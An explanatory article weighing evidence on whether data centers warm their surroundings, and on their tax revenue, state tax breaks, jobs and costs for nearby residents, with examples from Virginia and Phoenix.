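A claim that data centers create "heat islands" spread in 2026 after *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ et al., 2026) reported that land surfaces around the centers warmed by an average of 2°C (3.6°F) once they opened, with increases ranging from 0.3°C to 9.1°C. The paper found some warming up to 10 kilometers away and estimated that it could affect more than 340 million people.

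The study used satellite readings from 2004 to 2024 to compare the surface temperature at each data center after it opened with the average over earlier months or years. It covered only data centers outside dense urban areas. It did not compare them with new warehouses or other buildings, so it can't separate the heat of the computers from the effect of construction.

Surface temperature is also different from air temperature. It describes how hot the ground, a roof or a treetop would feel to the touch. On a sunny day, a parking lot can be far hotter than the air at head height, so a 2°C increase in surface temperature doesn't mean the neighborhood's air became 2°C warmer.

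Masley argues that the satellites detected only new buildings and pavement. Each reading covers a square 500 meters across, or about 62 acres. If 6 of those acres change from grass to a surface that is 20°C hotter, the average for the square rises by about 2°C even though the remaining grass is no warmer.

The computers also produce too little heat to explain the result. *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (Judge, 2026), written for the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports that most of the data centers in the study drew around 10 to 20 MW. Spread over a circle with a radius of one mile, 20 MW is about 2.5 watts per square meter. Masley estimates that it takes at least 10 watts per square meter to keep outdoor ground 1°C warmer. At that rate, the heat would warm the surface by only about 0.25°C even if all of it reached the ground, and most of it rises and blows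 away.

Masley admits it is puzzling that the temperature jumps when the data centers open, since construction should warm the surface gradually beforehand. Waste heat doesn't explain the jump well either, because operators usually switch on their computers over months or years. The recorded opening dates may be inaccurate.

A later study of 12 data centers near Tokyo found that the ground became 1.8°C to 2.2°C cooler by day after they opened, because their roofs reflected more sunlight than the fields they replaced. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) reports that the wider area warmed by less than 0.3°C at night, when waste heat should be easiest to detect. The study's lead author works for the Makuhari Development Corporation. The daytime cooling conflicts with Masley's view that buildings explain the warming, but both analyses count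 against waste heat as the cause.

The evidence is better for a slight warming of the air nearby. Researchers drove cars with temperature sensors around four Phoenix-area data centers between June and October 2025, measuring upwind and downwind at the same time. The air downwind was 1.3°F to 1.6°F warmer on average and at most 4°F warmer, according to Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). They detected the difference up to a third of a mile away.

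Those data centers drew 36 to 169 MW and mostly used air cooling. Evaporative cooling would probably warm the air less, because much of the heat leaves as water vapor. Residential land lay within a third of a mile of Project Tango, and the campus's planned 600 MW was more than three times the load of the largest Phoenix site. Its neighbors might therefore have noticed some extra warmth when the wind blew toward them. The added heat would matter most during a heat wave.

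### Tax revenue and tax breaks

In Virginia, counties can tax a data center's computers as well as its land and buildings. Servers lose value quickly, but operators replace them every few years, which helps maintain the tax base. If a county taxed equipment at 4% of its assessed value, a data center with $500 million of taxable equipment would pay $20 million a year. It would also need few public services, since it has no residents whose children need schooling.

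Loudoun County has benefited most. BMORENews describes a "billion-dollar local tax windfall" there that has helped lower property tax rates year after year. The county's real estate tax rate fell from $1.035 per $100 of assessed value in 2020 to $0.805 in 2025. On a home assessed at $700,000 in both years, that cuts the annual bill by $1,610. But assessments have also risen, which lets a county cut its rate without losing revenue, so data centers account for only part of the reduction.

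Few places can expect as much revenue from data centers. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that data centers' share of local revenue ranged from less than 1% to 31% in five areas with established data center industries. Relying heavily on them is also risky, because a county's revenue could fall quickly if companies stopped replacing their equipment or moved it elsewhere.

State tax breaks work against these local gains. Virginia exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on their equipment. The exemption cost an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Brookings. That is about $470 for each household in the state, including those in counties with no data centers to tax.

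The exemption is worth its cost only if it attracts projects that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Brookings found that the location of hyperscale data centers depends mainly on power, land and fiber. State incentives amount to about 2% of construction investment in counties with hyperscale sites, so many of those projects would probably go ahead without them. In counties with colocation facilities, incentives equal 62% of investment and may matter more, but those facilities create fewer jobs.

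### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Building a data center employs far more people than running it. Virginia's auditors reported that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center may have about 1,500 workers on site at the peak of construction, then needs about 50 permanent workers. A large campus can keep construction crews busy for years as it adds buildings, but many of those workers may live elsewhere.

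To estimate the lasting effect, Brookings compared places that got a data center with places where developers had announced one and then canceled it. This is better than comparing them with all other counties, because data centers tend to go where employment is already growing. Over ten years, data processing jobs rose by 56% and telecommunications jobs by 43%. These increases amount to only 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county, and wages did not change.

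The comparison included only 52 canceled projects, some of which may have failed for reasons that also affected local employment. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, though Brookings says donations did not influence the findings. Alvarez and colleagues also found lasting gains in employment, and the effect on construction was strongest in the early years.

The industry often emphasizes investment. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told NPR that data centers had brought $24 billion in capital investment to Virginia in one year. Much of a data center's cost is for chips and other equipment made elsewhere, so investment is a poor measure of what local people earn.

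### Who gains and who pays

| Group | Likely benefits | Likely costs |
|---|---|---|
| Owners who sell land for the site | A high sale price | Few |
| Homeowners elsewhere in the county | Lower taxes or better services; possibly higher home values | More competition for land |
| The closest homeowners | The same tax benefits | Noise, some heat and possibly a lower sale price |
| Renters and first-time buyers | Some jobs and better public services | Higher home prices in much of the county |
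| Construction workers | Well-paid temporary work | The need to move on when it ends |
| Taxpayers elsewhere in the state | Some extra business and income tax revenue | Lost sales tax revenue |
| Neighbors just across the county line | Possibly some jobs | Noise and heat without the local tax revenue |

The tax benefit may not compensate the closest homeowners. A 1.8% loss on a $700,000 home is $12,600. Even if data centers accounted for the whole $1,610 annual tax saving in the Loudoun example, the owner would need almost eight years to recover that loss. A 6.8% loss would take about 30 years to recover.
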